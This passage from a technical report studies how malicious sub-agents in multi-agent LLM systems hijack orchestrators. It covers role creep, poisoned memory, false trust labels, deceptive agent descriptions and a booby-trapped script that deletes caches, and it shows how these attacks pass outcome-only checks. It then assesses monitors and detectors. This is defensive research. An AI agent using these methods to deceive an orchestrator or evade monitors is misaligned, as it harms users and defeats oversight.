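### Tasks that succeed with the wrong agent involved

*The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem on newer models in October 2026. The attacker is a sub-agent that tries to take part in tasks outside its assigned area. For example, a shopping company's agent might try to see what else a user buys. The user's task can succeed while the attacker gains information or influence.

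The simulated system had an orchestrator and nine sub-agents, each with its own area, such as payments, email or photos. The researchers assembled 188 tasks, adapting 155 from two existing benchmarks and writing 33 themselves. They ran each task without an attack, looked at which agents took part, and decided by hand which agents the task needed. About half the tasks needed only one. For example, sending a friend a greeting needs only the messaging agent, so any involvement by the payment agent is out of scope.

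In the main experiment, the malicious agent could try to influence the orchestrator during one task within its own area. Two to four ordinary tasks followed, without further attack messages. The researchers judged participation from the execution trace in two steps:

1. Software checked whether the malicious agent was on the path to the agent that did the work, or had replied to the orchestrator before the orchestrator delegated the task.
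2. If so, GPT-5.6-Sol read the messages and judged whether the malicious agent had directed the work or influenced the decision about who should do it.

The attack success rate is the share of out-of-scope tasks that met both conditions. The loss of task success is the task success rate in clean runs minus the rate in attacked runs. The attacker in the table always runs on Qwen3.8-Flash. The simpler attacks use only the malicious agent's own messages, and the others also use other agents or a web page.

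| Orchestrator | Simpler attacks: success | Simpler attacks: loss of task success | Other attacks: success | Other attacks: loss of task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

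With Gemini-3.6-Flash as the orchestrator, the simpler attacks brought the malicious agent into 58% of the tasks that should not have involved it, yet the system still completed 93% of its tasks. If the two rates cover roughly the same tasks, only 7 of every 100 failed, so at least 51 involved the malicious agent and still finished correctly.

A redirected task can look normal because the benchmark counts a task as successful when the right tool calls occur and have the expected effects. In the more serious form of the attack, the orchestrator gives the task to the malicious agent, which passes it to the right agent and relays the result. The payment agent still makes the correct payment, so the task passes a check that examines the payment but not which other agents handled the request.

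GPT-5.6-Sol's losses were larger. A company that tracked success over hundreds of tasks might notice a drop of 11 or 22 percentage points, but it would still have to find the cause and identify the affected tasks, including those that succeeded.

Traces show much more, provided someone knows which agents each task needs. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same two-step method to clean runs, they found that out-of-scope agents took part in only 0.29% to 1.61% of tasks, depending on the model. But people had set the limits for each task in advance, and the judge also received the attack messages from earlier in the session. A working monitor would have neither advantage. The attack success rates therefore measure how often the attacks worked on orchestrators, and nobody has yet shown that a monitor could find these cases as reliably without that help.

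Counting tool calls might be an easier way to spot a redirected task. Compared with a clean run of the same task, successful attacks added 4.43 tool calls on average and unsuccessful ones added 0.58. A company can't rerun every invoice under clean conditions, but it could compare each invoice's tool-call count with the counts for past invoices of the same type. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many false alarms this would cause, and a blurred scan or a failed lookup can also add calls.

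### Effects that outlast the attack

The orchestrator's memory can keep misdirecting work after the attacker has stopped. Zhang and colleagues followed one system running on Qwen3.8-Flash through 100 tasks. It received nine attacks, the last at task 63. Every five tasks, the system copied selected facts from its own summaries into a section of memory that the model reads on each later task. The copied material could include false claims about the malicious agent's role.

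Out-of-scope participation, measured over the 15 most recent ordinary tasks, was near zero at first and reached 20% to 30% as the attacks accumulated. It kept rising after the last attack, to about 67% near task 80, then declined without returning to zero. These figures come from a single run, so the exact values could easily have been different. Repetition also helped the attacker in separate tests. With Kimi-K3, the success rate rose from about 20% after one attack to nearly 90% after nine.

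A trace of task 80 alone might show that the wrong agent took part, but it would contain no new attack message to explain why. An investigator would need the memory entries the orchestrator read for that task and a record of which earlier message each entry came from.

Adding a warning to the orchestrator's instructions not to trust other agents' claims about their own permissions helped in some cases. When the attacker simply claimed a larger role, the warning cut its success rate against GPT-5.6-Sol from 83% to 26%. The warning had little effect when the attacker misrepresented unrelated requests as part of a task it was already doing. When the attacker pointed to a web page as evidence, the warning cut its success rate against Gemini-3.6-Flash from 79% to 16% but made GPT-5.6-Sol more vulnerable. Giving the models more time to reason didn't consistently help either.

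Support from other agents can make a weak claim persuasive. Gemini-3.6-Flash accepted an unsupported claim of a larger role in 16% of cases, but in 97% when the attacker first misled honest sub-agents into recommending it. A monitor that examined only the malicious agent's messages to the orchestrator would miss these recommendations because they came from uncompromised agents.

### Trust in a label

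An orchestrator can also consult all the agents it should and then trust the wrong one. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies this with TrustFork, a benchmark published in September 2026. In each task, an orchestrator can consult four sub-agents, three that work for the user and one with a private goal that leads towards harm. The orchestrator also sees labels for the sub-agents, which can be false, such as the name of the underlying model or whether it comes from the same family as the orchestrator's own model.

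In one run, a user asked for more disk space, and the orchestrator gave the job to a sub-agent falsely labeled as part of the orchestrator's own model family. The sub-agent ran a booby-trapped cleaning script that deleted every cache directory. Another sub-agent checked the work only after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success.

TrustFork has 1,890 tasks, built from 30 risk scenarios. The researchers tested 16 systems built from eight orchestrator models and three harnesses (the software that runs the agents and passes messages between them). This produced 27,826 valid trajectories, or recorded runs in which the orchestrator consulted the required number of sub-agents. A language model judged the runs, and on the measure described next, its judgments matched those of human experts in 92.7% of a sample of 96.

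When another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still followed the risky response or let the risky sub-agent carry out the work in an average of 72.0% of cases across the 16 systems, with individual systems ranging from 48% to 100%. These rates apply only to runs that contained a contradiction. The paper lists 760 runs in which the risky sub-agent kept its authority after being contradicted, under 3% of all runs.

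Consulting more agents didn't solve the problem. Mao and colleagues looked at tasks in which the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents and at least one recommended something dangerous. A safer response was available in 84.0% of these tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

Final outcomes were again a poor guide to what happened during the run. Kimi-K2.6 had one of the lowest scores for harm at the end of a task, yet it stuck with the risky sub-agent every time another sub-agent contradicted that one. A company that compared models only by their outcomes would have rated it among the safer choices.

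Labels seem to affect which sub-agents the orchestrator asks. The orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks with truthful family labels and in 74.6% with reversed labels. However, in the paired examples the paper describes in detail, the mix of models behind the sub-agents changed along with the label, so the label may not account for the whole difference.

Mao and colleagues hid the labels with one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3, in all three harnesses. This improved 20 of 24 measurements. The score for failing to recognise a security risk fell by 6 to 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and orchestrators became somewhat more willing to change their minds after new evidence. But final harm fell in only one harness and rose slightly in the other two.

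Certifying the labels as genuine was worse, raising final harm in all three harnesses, most of all in OpenCode, where the score went from 17.6 to 24.1. The researchers think certification makes a label more persuasive, although a genuine label doesn't make an agent's advice safe. That explanation is plausible but not well established, because they tested only one model.

To investigate a case like this, a monitor would need to know which label the orchestrator saw, which model actually ran, and which responses reached the orchestrator. Under OpenClaw, one of the harnesses, a safer response was visible to the orchestrator in only 20.0% of tasks, even when the harness had started every sub-agent the orchestrator requested. A log of what the sub-agents wrote could therefore make the orchestrator look more reckless than it was.

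The timing of a correction also matters. Among runs where the orchestrator consulted all four sub-agents and received contradicting evidence, the risk spread in 13.4% of those where it corrected course before the first action and in 56.5% of those where it corrected course afterwards. An alarm raised after the payment agent has sent the money may help an investigation, but it can't stop the payment.

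### What exposes each kind of misrouting

Misrouting in the invoice system can involve a forbidden route, a permitted but unnecessary route, or a normal route with altered instructions. Each requires more evidence to detect than the one before.

A monitor can detect a forbidden route, such as one that skips a compulsory supplier check, from the record of hand-offs alone. It compares that record with a graph of permitted routes or a rule about the order of hand-offs.

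Restricting how agents communicate can change the form of an attack without stopping it. In one of their defence tests, Zhang and colleagues allowed sub-agents to communicate only with the orchestrator, so a malicious agent could no longer pass work to others. In the attack that used recommendations from misled agents, this stopped the malicious agent from taking over any tasks. But the malicious agent still influenced the orchestrator's decisions in more than 85% of cases with both GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini-3.6-Flash, because the orchestrator could still ask for its advice.

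The remaining case is a route that is permitted but unnecessary. Suppose the converter persuades the orchestrator to ask it for approval before every payment. The orchestrator is allowed to contact the converter, the other steps go ahead as usual, and Northgate receives the correct £4,200. A monitor needs the invoice's currency to detect this, as it does for any detour to the converter. If something in the orchestrator's memory prompted the requests, the memory record can show where it came from.

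When the instructions are altered, even the list of hand-offs is normal. All eight steps of the clean trace take place in the right order and between the right agents. But at step 5, the orchestrator asks the risk agent to check only whether the amount is plausible, leaving out the usual comparison of the account with earlier payments. The risk agent follows the instruction and reports a low risk.

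An outside agent can cause this through its description alone. In *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed the description of one sub-agent at a time in a system with a central orchestrator. The orchestrator reads all the descriptions when it plans, so one of them can influence how it divides the task, which agents it chooses and what it tells them to do, even if it never calls the agent with the altered description. In the invoice system, the converter's description could affect the instructions to the risk agent even when no currency needs converting.

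On GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, the most damaging description reduced task success from 84.31% to 37.25%. Others more than doubled the running time or the amount of text the models processed. These are the worst results from eight types of manipulation, some of which also changed the route, so they don't isolate the effect of altered instructions. Such a large drop in task success would be easy to notice, but a small omission from the risk agent's instructions would be much harder to spot, because most invoices are legitimate and would still be processed correctly.

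A monitor can detect altered instructions by comparing the text of each hand-off with the user's request and the company's standard procedure. The agent responsible may not appear in the trace, so to find the cause, an investigator also needs a copy of every description the orchestrator read when it made the plan, including those of agents it never used.

Odd wording in an agent's description is weak evidence of an attack. Yu and colleagues examined 32,000 descriptions from three public agent marketplaces and found that at least 23.35% contained material beyond what the agent does, its inputs and outputs, and its conditions of use. This material included sweeping claims about the agent's abilities and statements aimed at the orchestrator. A monitor that flagged all of it would raise an alarm about nearly a quarter of ordinary descriptions.

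The researchers' defence, DescGuard, rewrites each description before the orchestrator reads it, so it doesn't need to judge intent. It keeps only those four kinds of information and removes any advice about how to plan or what other agents should do. In their tests, this brought the planning measures and task performance close to their original levels, and it had little effect on planning when the descriptions were honest.

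## How can a plausible but false result be checked?

In attack B, every hand-off is correct and only the account number is false, so a monitor has to check the number itself. It can use evidence ranging from the text of one message to records the agents can't alter. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, but a value can pass several of them and still be false.

### Checks on one account number

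The false account number, which ends in 2094 instead of 7731, could come from the supplier-record agent or from its lookup tool. The table shows which checks would catch it in each case.

| Check | Agent changed the number | Tool returned the wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range | Misses it | Misses it |
| Consistency with the hand-offs | Misses it | Misses it |
| Consistency with a trace that includes the lookup | Catches it | Misses it |
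| Repeating the lookup with the same tool, outside the agent | Catches it | Misses it |
| Lookup in an independent record | Catches it | Catches it |
| Second agent using the same tool | Catches it | Misses it |
| Language model judging the reply alone | Misses it | Misses it |

**Format and range.** Software can confirm that an account number has the right length, or that an invoice total isn't negative. The account ending in 2094 passes because it is a real account, though it belongs to someone else. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes a similar problem in drug manufacturing, where an agent rates a fault as minor, major or critical. Software can check that the answer is one of those three words and that a critical rating leads to a notice to the regulator. If the agent wrongly answers "minor", both checks pass, because the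 word is valid and a minor rating requires no notice.

Format checks are still useful because agents often overlook missing information. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran multi-agent systems more than 29,000 times, mostly with a deliberate fault in one message. Among failed runs with complete detection records, 76.2% of those with part of a message missing had continued without any immediate failure signal, compared with 26.3% of those with altered content. Checking each message against a list of required fields would catch many of the incomplete ones.

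**Consistency with the rest of the run.** Steps 5 and 7 of the invoice trace also contain 2094, but the orchestrator copied it from step 4, so they add no evidence that it is correct. If the invoice shows bank details, the invoice reader could extract them for the monitor to compare with 2094, although a forged invoice could contain the false number too.

**Recomputation** means repeating the work that produced a result. If the converter reports that €5,000 is £4,200 at a rate of 0.84, software can redo the multiplication, but this doesn't show whether 0.84 was the right rate. An account number involves no arithmetic, so the monitor repeats the lookup instead. It has to query the register directly, because a compromised agent can give the same false answer twice.

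In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, forwarding another copy of a corrupted message preserved the error, while fetching the information again from its source could repair it. In one test of a sequential system, all 18 unprotected runs failed. With protection, all 18 runs succeeded when the fault affected only the first delivery, but none succeeded when it also affected the repeat deliveries.

To save resources, their system fetched information again only when a message had failed a check. This removed two web requests from each clean run, 15.4% of the total in the sequential layout. That approach wouldn't work against attack B, because the false number passes the initial check. The company would have to repeat the lookup before every payment, or at least every large one.

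**Independent records.** A record is independent only if the original fault can't have reached it. A nightly copy of the supplier register is no help if someone changed the register last week. The bank's confirmation would expose the false account number, and so would a call to Northgate on a phone number the company already had. Earlier payments would show that 2094 is new, but an honest supplier that changes banks would cause the same alarm, and a new supplier has no earlier payments.

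**A second agent or a judge.** Another agent can help if it looks up the number itself. If it only rereads the message, it must judge whether the number seems plausible, as a language model acting as judge does, and confident wording can mislead both. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found that a misleading comment could get faulty code accepted in all six systems they studied. A judge that also received the bank's confirmation would probably notice the mismatch, but ordinary software could compare the two numbers with less computation. Judges are more useful for text that has no exact value to match.

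### How much a vote can help

Redundancy means having several checkers do the same job and comparing their answers. Suppose three checkers each decide whether an account belongs to Northgate, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when exactly two checkers are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose all three checkers use the same register, which is corrupt 5% of the time in a way that misleads them all. The majority is then wrong in those cases and in 2.8% of the rest:

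0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 ≈ 0.077

The error rate is now about 7.7%, and the register accounts for roughly two-thirds of it. Using five checkers would lower the rate only to 5.8%, and no number of checkers could lower it below 5%. The company would reduce errors more by giving the checkers separate sources.

The voting rule also matters. If the company pays only when all three independent checkers approve, a false account gets through 0.1% of the time instead of 2.8%. But at least one checker will wrongly reject a correct account 27.1% of the time, so someone has to deal with many held payments.

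Checkers from separate sources aren't fully independent if their underlying models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on public benchmarks. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated relationship, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, so picking the three best models may produce less independence than a company expects.

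An earlier comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found that, of more than 12,000 questions, 160 were answered incorrectly by all 37 of its models. Each question had nine wrong options, yet on one question all 37 models chose the same one. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the benchmark's answer key, which would mark models wrong for agreeing on the right answer. The models are also old, so the exact rates may have changed.

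A company can measure how often its own checkers make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For two of the independent checkers above, this share would be 0.01/0.19, or about 5%. With the shared register, it would be about 26%. The company needs test cases with known answers to calculate this.

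### Why agreement isn't truth

If up to *f* checkers are compromised and all the others are right, 2*f* + 1 checkers are enough for a correct majority, provided that trusted software collects and counts the votes. Without that software, the checkers have to compare answers among themselves, and a compromised checker can tell each of the others something different.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), described this as a general sending an order to lieutenants, any of whom may be traitors, as may the general. A solution has to satisfy two conditions:

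1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the general is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the general sent.

Three participants can't do this if one is a traitor. Suppose the general tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant claims the general said to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the general gave conflicting orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. Four participants can tolerate one traitor. The three lieutenants tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports against one false one. If the general is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and share the same reports, so they reach the same decision.

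More generally, tolerating *f* participants that may behave in any way requires at least 3*f* + 1 participants in total. This result assumes that messages arrive unaltered, and that recipients know who sent them and can detect a missing message. It also assumes that all participants can contact each other directly and communicate in synchronized rounds. If participants can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, the 3*f* + 1 requirement no longer applies.

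Neither condition requires the order to be good. If a compromised supplier-record agent takes the general's role and sends 2094 to everyone, the honest agents can agree on 2094 and satisfy both conditions. The same can happen if the agent is honest but the register is wrong. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from causing the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan, but they didn't try to define a bad plan. They suggested having every general observe the enemy and taking a majority of the observations. This helps only if most of the observations are right.

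Language-model agents can struggle to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on any one of their starting numbers. With no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Adding faulty agents mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the others to an invalid result. In a system like this, a vote would stall more often than it would produce a false result.

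Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, also found that agents failed to agree even when there were enough honest participants to meet the classical requirement. Discarding the highest and lowest proposals in each round raised the success rate to about 100%, though the faulty agents in this test always pushed towards the extremes. The invoice company could use the same filter for exchange-rate quotes, but not for account numbers, because the middle one of several account numbers is no more likely to be right than the others. Both studies used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones may agree more reliably.

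*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), however, reports that agents maintained consensus on school mathematics problems even when six-sevenths of the agents were malicious. A likely explanation is that an honest agent can solve such a problem itself and ignore the others. It can't work out Northgate's account number by reasoning, so the mathematics result offers little reassurance here. The classical requirement also depends on a known upper limit on the number of faulty agents. That number can grow while a system is running if one compromised agent affects others, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out.

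### Experiments with faulty agents

Huang and colleagues measured how much damage one faulty agent does. They tested six systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In one set of tests, they rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors. In another, they left the agent alone and inserted errors into its messages. The average losses, on a 100-point scale, depended on the layout:

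| Layout | How agents communicate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent directs others, which also talk to one another | 5.5 |
| Flat | All agents talk to one another | 10.5 |
| Linear | Each agent passes work to the next | 23.7 |

The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the hierarchical layout (12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods), so the ranking is safer to rely on than the exact figures. Huang et al. think the hierarchical systems did well because the higher-level agent saw several agents' answers to the same part of the task. The invoice company's orchestrator receives only one answer about Northgate's account, so it wouldn't give the company the same protection.

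Zhou and colleagues' results support this reading, although their ranking looks very different. With faults in the messages, their hierarchical system completed only 3.2% of tasks and their sequential one 3.3%. The hierarchical system had a single worker reporting to a supervisor, so the supervisor had nothing to compare. Their "flat" layout completed 53.0%. It was a sequence with one extra path that took the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the final decision. Switching to this layout recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to a different model recovered at most 4.5%.

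The extra path contained the same worker's evidence, copied before the fault occurred, so it protected against damage between agents. If the worker had invented the evidence, both paths would have contained the same false result.

Huang and colleagues also tested two ways to recover from errors. One gave every agent a "challenger" instruction to question the others' work, and the other added an "inspector" agent to read and correct all messages. One three-agent programming system scored 76.2 without faults and 43.3 with a faulty programmer agent. Using both methods raised the score to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. This was the best result, and the task was favourable because many programming errors are visible in the code and the system also had a compiler to check that the code would run.

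The methods did much worse in a later test. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) used harder programming tasks and a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini. They compared the challenger and inspector with their own system, in which agents review one another's work against criteria for each role, and a new agent replaces one that keeps failing. The table shows task success and, in brackets, the share of affected agents that each method identified.

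| Task and fault | Challenger and inspector | MA-Mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop programs, random damage to outputs | 47.4% (0.86) | 67.9% (0.82) |
| Desktop programs, deliberately misleading outputs | 4.4% (0.46) | 52.1% (0.56) |
| Web programs, random damage to outputs | 14.0% (0.75) | 54.1% (0.75) |
| Web programs, deliberately misleading outputs | 4.1% (0.44) | 44.4% (0.60) |

Random damage meant replacing, deleting or shuffling words, which reviewers can often spot without knowing the right answer. Both methods found fewer affected agents when the output was meant to mislead, which is the case that resembles attack B. Even MA-Mesh missed 40% to 44% of those agents. Lee and colleagues were comparing their own method with a rival, so an independent comparison would be useful. They also give no false-positive rate, though they say the challenger and inspector flagged too many outputs whose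 meaning was still intact.

A multi-agent system can produce a good final result even when its agents fail to check their evidence. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, every faulted run of the flat layout succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. Checking the evidence removed these errors without changing the success rate, so a company that tested its reviewing agent only by counting completed tasks would have seen no benefit.

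### Results with no cheap check

Summaries, forecasts and risk judgements can't be checked against a register entry. A checker can compare each sentence of a summary with its source, which should expose invented claims. Omissions are harder to find because every sentence in the summary can still be true. If a summary of a supplier's history leaves out a fraud complaint, someone has to read the source to notice.

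A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known, and even then one outcome is weak evidence. If an agent gives a 20% chance that Northgate will deliver late and the delivery is late, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Over many forecasts, the company can check whether about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance happened. This could reveal a persistent bias, but only after the company has acted on the forecasts.

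The risk agent's "low risk" rating is a similar judgement. Other agents may not be much help in checking it, since Huang and colleagues found that agents often overlooked errors in translation and text evaluation, which have no strict standard of correctness.

Rombach and colleagues propose sending a decision to a person when the stakes are high or the model is uncertain. Conformal prediction is one way to measure that uncertainty. A company using it first collects past cases with known answers and uses them to set a threshold. For each new case, the method produces a set of possible ratings that should include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. The system can continue if the set contains only "low risk", but a person decides if it also contains "high risk".

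The method is better at finding difficult cases than deliberately false results. The 95% figure holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, and they may not during an attack. The company also has to calculate the uncertainty outside the agent it is checking, because a compromised agent could claim to be certain.

Random sampling doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. Suppose the risk agent gives false ratings for 2% of invoices and a person reviews a random 5% of all invoices, always recognising a false rating. The chance that any given invoice is both false and reviewed is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. The probability of finding at least one false rating among *n* invoices is

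1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a company reviews a random 5% of invoices and its agent gives 2% of invoices a false rating, the chance that reviewers have seen at least one false rating is about 63% after 1,000 invoices. It reaches 95% only after about 3,000, by which time the agent will have produced around 60 false ratings. If reviewers recognise only half of the false ratings they see, the company needs about twice as many invoices to have the same chance of detecting the fault. Sampling can find a persistent fault, but a single false rating on a very large invoice has only a 5% chance of being reviewed.

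The company could improve those odds by having a person review every payment above a certain amount and every payment to a new or changed account, plus a random sample of the rest. Reviewers should see the original invoice and supplier history, and record their own rating before seeing the agent's. A person would then review the payment to the account ending in 2094, even if the risk agent had rated it low risk.

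## Can a compromised agent be found by comparing agents with one another?

A company that can't check every result can look for the agent most likely to have produced a false one. Graph anomaly detection does this by comparing what agents write. It works well when several agents discuss the same question, because a compromised agent tends to differ from the rest. In the invoice system, each agent has its own job, so the agents normally differ from one another.

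### From messages to a score

The method has four steps:

1. Each agent becomes a node in a graph.
2. An edge joins two agents if one reads the other's messages. The graph resembles those that monitors use to check routes, but the content of the messages matters more here.
3. A language model turns each agent's text into an embedding.
4. The detector predicts each agent's embedding from the other agents or from the topic, and scores the agent by its distance from that prediction.

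Suppose four agents answer the same question and the detector compares each reply's embedding with the average of all four. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The average of the invented positions below is (2.5, 2.5).

| Agent | Position of its reply | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent 1 | (1, 1) | 2.12 |
| Honest agent 2 | (1, 2) | 1.58 |
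| Honest agent 3 | (2, 1) | 1.58 |
| Compromised agent | (6, 6) | 4.95 |

The compromised agent has the highest score, even though its own reply has pulled the average towards it.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this idea at two levels in a detector called XG-Guard. The sentence level uses one embedding for each agent's whole reply, and the word level uses one for each token (a word or part of a word). A short malicious phrase in a long, ordinary reply may barely change the sentence-level embedding but still stand out among the tokens.

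At each level, XG-Guard uses a graph neural network, which updates each node with information from the nodes connected to it. For the sentence level, the calculation is

h = GNN(x, A) + x

where x is the embedding of the agent's reply and A records which agents read which. The second x adds the agent's own embedding back in. Without it, repeated mixing with the neighbours could smooth away whatever made a compromised agent's reply unusual.

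XG-Guard then averages h over all the agents to get a prototype, which represents the theme of the dialogue. An agent's sentence-level score is its distance from that prototype. Its word-level score is the average distance of its tokens from a separate word-level prototype.

To combine the scores, XG-Guard puts both on the same scale and calculates

final score = sentence score + c × word score

where c is the covariance of the two sets of scores. It is positive if agents with high scores at one level tend to have high scores at the other, and negative if they tend to have low ones. A few striking words can drag the word-level prototype towards the attacker, which makes honest agents look anomalous at that level. The two levels then rank the agents in opposite orders, c becomes negative, and the formula reverses the misleading word scores. This correction depends on the sentence-level ranking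 being right.

With the correction, XG-Guard's AUROC was 0.996 on tool attacks in a tree-shaped system. When Pan and colleagues simply averaged the two scores instead, it fell to 0.483, slightly worse than chance.

The word-level distances, multiplied by c, also show which words contributed most to an alarm. In the published examples, some of these words came from phrases used to press other agents to accept a claim. Punctuation marks sometimes scored highly too, so an investigator can't take every high-scoring token as evidence.

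XG-Guard trains only on clean dialogues, learning to place each agent near the theme of its own dialogue and far from the themes of other dialogues. Pan and colleagues tested it on six combinations of task and attack, each in four layouts. The attacks changed agents' standing instructions, misused their tools or put false records in their memory. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

Across these 24 settings, XG-Guard's AUROC ranged from 0.871 to 0.996. BlindGuard, an earlier detector that also trains without examples of attacks, ranged from 0.560 to 0.942. G-Safeguard, which learns from labelled attacks, did best, at 0.951 to 1.000. Two of XG-Guard's reported results are below 0.90, although the paper's text puts it above 0.90 in every setting.

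A high AUROC shows that XG-Guard ranks agents well, but a company also needs to know whether there is an attack. In these tests, XG-Guard labelled the three highest-scoring agents as attackers. The same rule would flag three honest agents in a clean run, so a monitor in real use would need a score threshold instead.

Removing the flagged agents helped more in some tests than in others. In a star-shaped system under memory attacks, 26% of agents were behaving wrongly after three rounds without a defence, compared with under 1% with XG-Guard. In tests on maths problems where the attack changed agents' instructions, XG-Guard reduced the share only from 15% to 11.7%.

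### Following a false claim over time

A single round doesn't show whether an agent started an error or picked it up from another agent. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses a graph with a separate node for each agent in every round, and an edge from each reply to the agents that read it in the next round.

GUARDIAN's neural network compresses this graph, including the earlier rounds, then reconstructs the latest replies and connections. An agent gets a high score if the network reconstructs that agent's part of the graph badly. GUARDIAN removes the highest-scoring agent before the discussion continues, and the network keeps training on the remaining agents' discussion.

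In the main tests, four agents with the same role debated the same question. The researchers compared GUARDIAN with several alternatives, including Huang and colleagues' challenger and inspector methods. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers with GPT-4o when one agent was compromised.

| Method | General knowledge | Maths | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate without a defence | 70.2 | 45.2 | 22.2 |
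| Challenger | 45.2 | 49.3 | 20.8 |
| Inspector | 38.6 | 44.7 | 22.9 |
| DyLAN | 80.1 | 70.3 | 37.3 |
| GUARDIAN, current round only | 80.5 | 71.3 | 38.5 |
| GUARDIAN with earlier rounds | 81.5 | 72.1 | 39.4 |

DyLAN, which selects useful agents as it runs and stops when they agree, achieved most of the improvement over ordinary debate without an attack detector. Including earlier rounds added only about one percentage point to GUARDIAN's accuracy. In another test, on maths problems with seven GPT-3.5 Turbo agents and no attacker, including them reduced accuracy from 53.2% to 45.5%. These results only weakly support the idea that using earlier rounds improves detection.

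GUARDIAN also removed agents that had done nothing wrong. In tests with one compromised agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 8% and 22% of its detections were false, depending on the dataset. Zhou, Wang and Yang argue that these mistakes do little harm because the remaining agents can still answer the question. The invoice company has only one supplier-record agent, so removing it by mistake would stop the payment.

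*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers from the honest agents they mislead, which it calls "infected", by how their answers change over time. An infected agent gives a good answer at first but later adopts the attacker's false one. It can then keep spreading the error after the monitor has dealt with the attacker. In a preliminary experiment, the attack did more damage when the researchers defended only against attackers than when they also dealt with infected agents.

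For each agent, INFA-Guard looks at the latest reply, the change since the previous one and the average over all rounds. It then estimates two probabilities, that the agent is an attacker and that it is infected. Training also relies on a rule about the graph: an infected agent must have caught the error from a neighbour. If the model thinks an agent is infected but its neighbours are clean, it incurs a penalty:

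penalty = P × (1 − a)² × (1 − b)²

Here P is the estimated probability that the agent is infected. Among its neighbours, *a* is the highest probability of being an attacker and *b* is the highest probability of being infected. If P is 0.8 and *a* and *b* are both 0.1, the penalty is about 0.52. If *a* rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.006, because the infected agent has a likely source of the infection next to it.

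The INFA-Guard paper compares its method with six other defences, including G-Safeguard, the challenger and the inspector. After three rounds of tool attacks on GPT-4o-mini agents, 67.5% of agents behaved wrongly without a defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard. For memory attacks, the figures were 38.3%, 18.0% and 6.1%. But with Qwen3-235B agents, the AgentSafe defence did better against tool attacks, with 0.3% of agents behaving wrongly compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard.

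These percentages measure detection and repair together, so they don't show how accurately INFA-Guard identifies attackers. INFA-Guard also needs labelled attacks for training and at least one round of dialogue before it can assess any agent.

The neighbour rule would help the invoice company less than it helps in a debate. Every sub-agent exchanges messages only with the orchestrator, so if the risk agent is infected, the rule points to the orchestrator as the source. But the orchestrator may have been infected by any of the other sub-agents. If the supplier register is wrong, there may be no compromised agent.

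INFA-Guard's repair method is also unsuited to specialists. It replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of a trusted agent, including that agent's role, memory and tools, so a copy of the risk agent, for example, couldn't look up Northgate's account.

### Comparing an agent with its own role

*MAStitch* (Vaknin, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to compare each agent's actions with its configuration, which lists its role, goals, tasks and tools. This avoids comparing agents that have different jobs. A supplier-record agent that tried to send a payment would fail this check even if every other agent behaved just as unusually.

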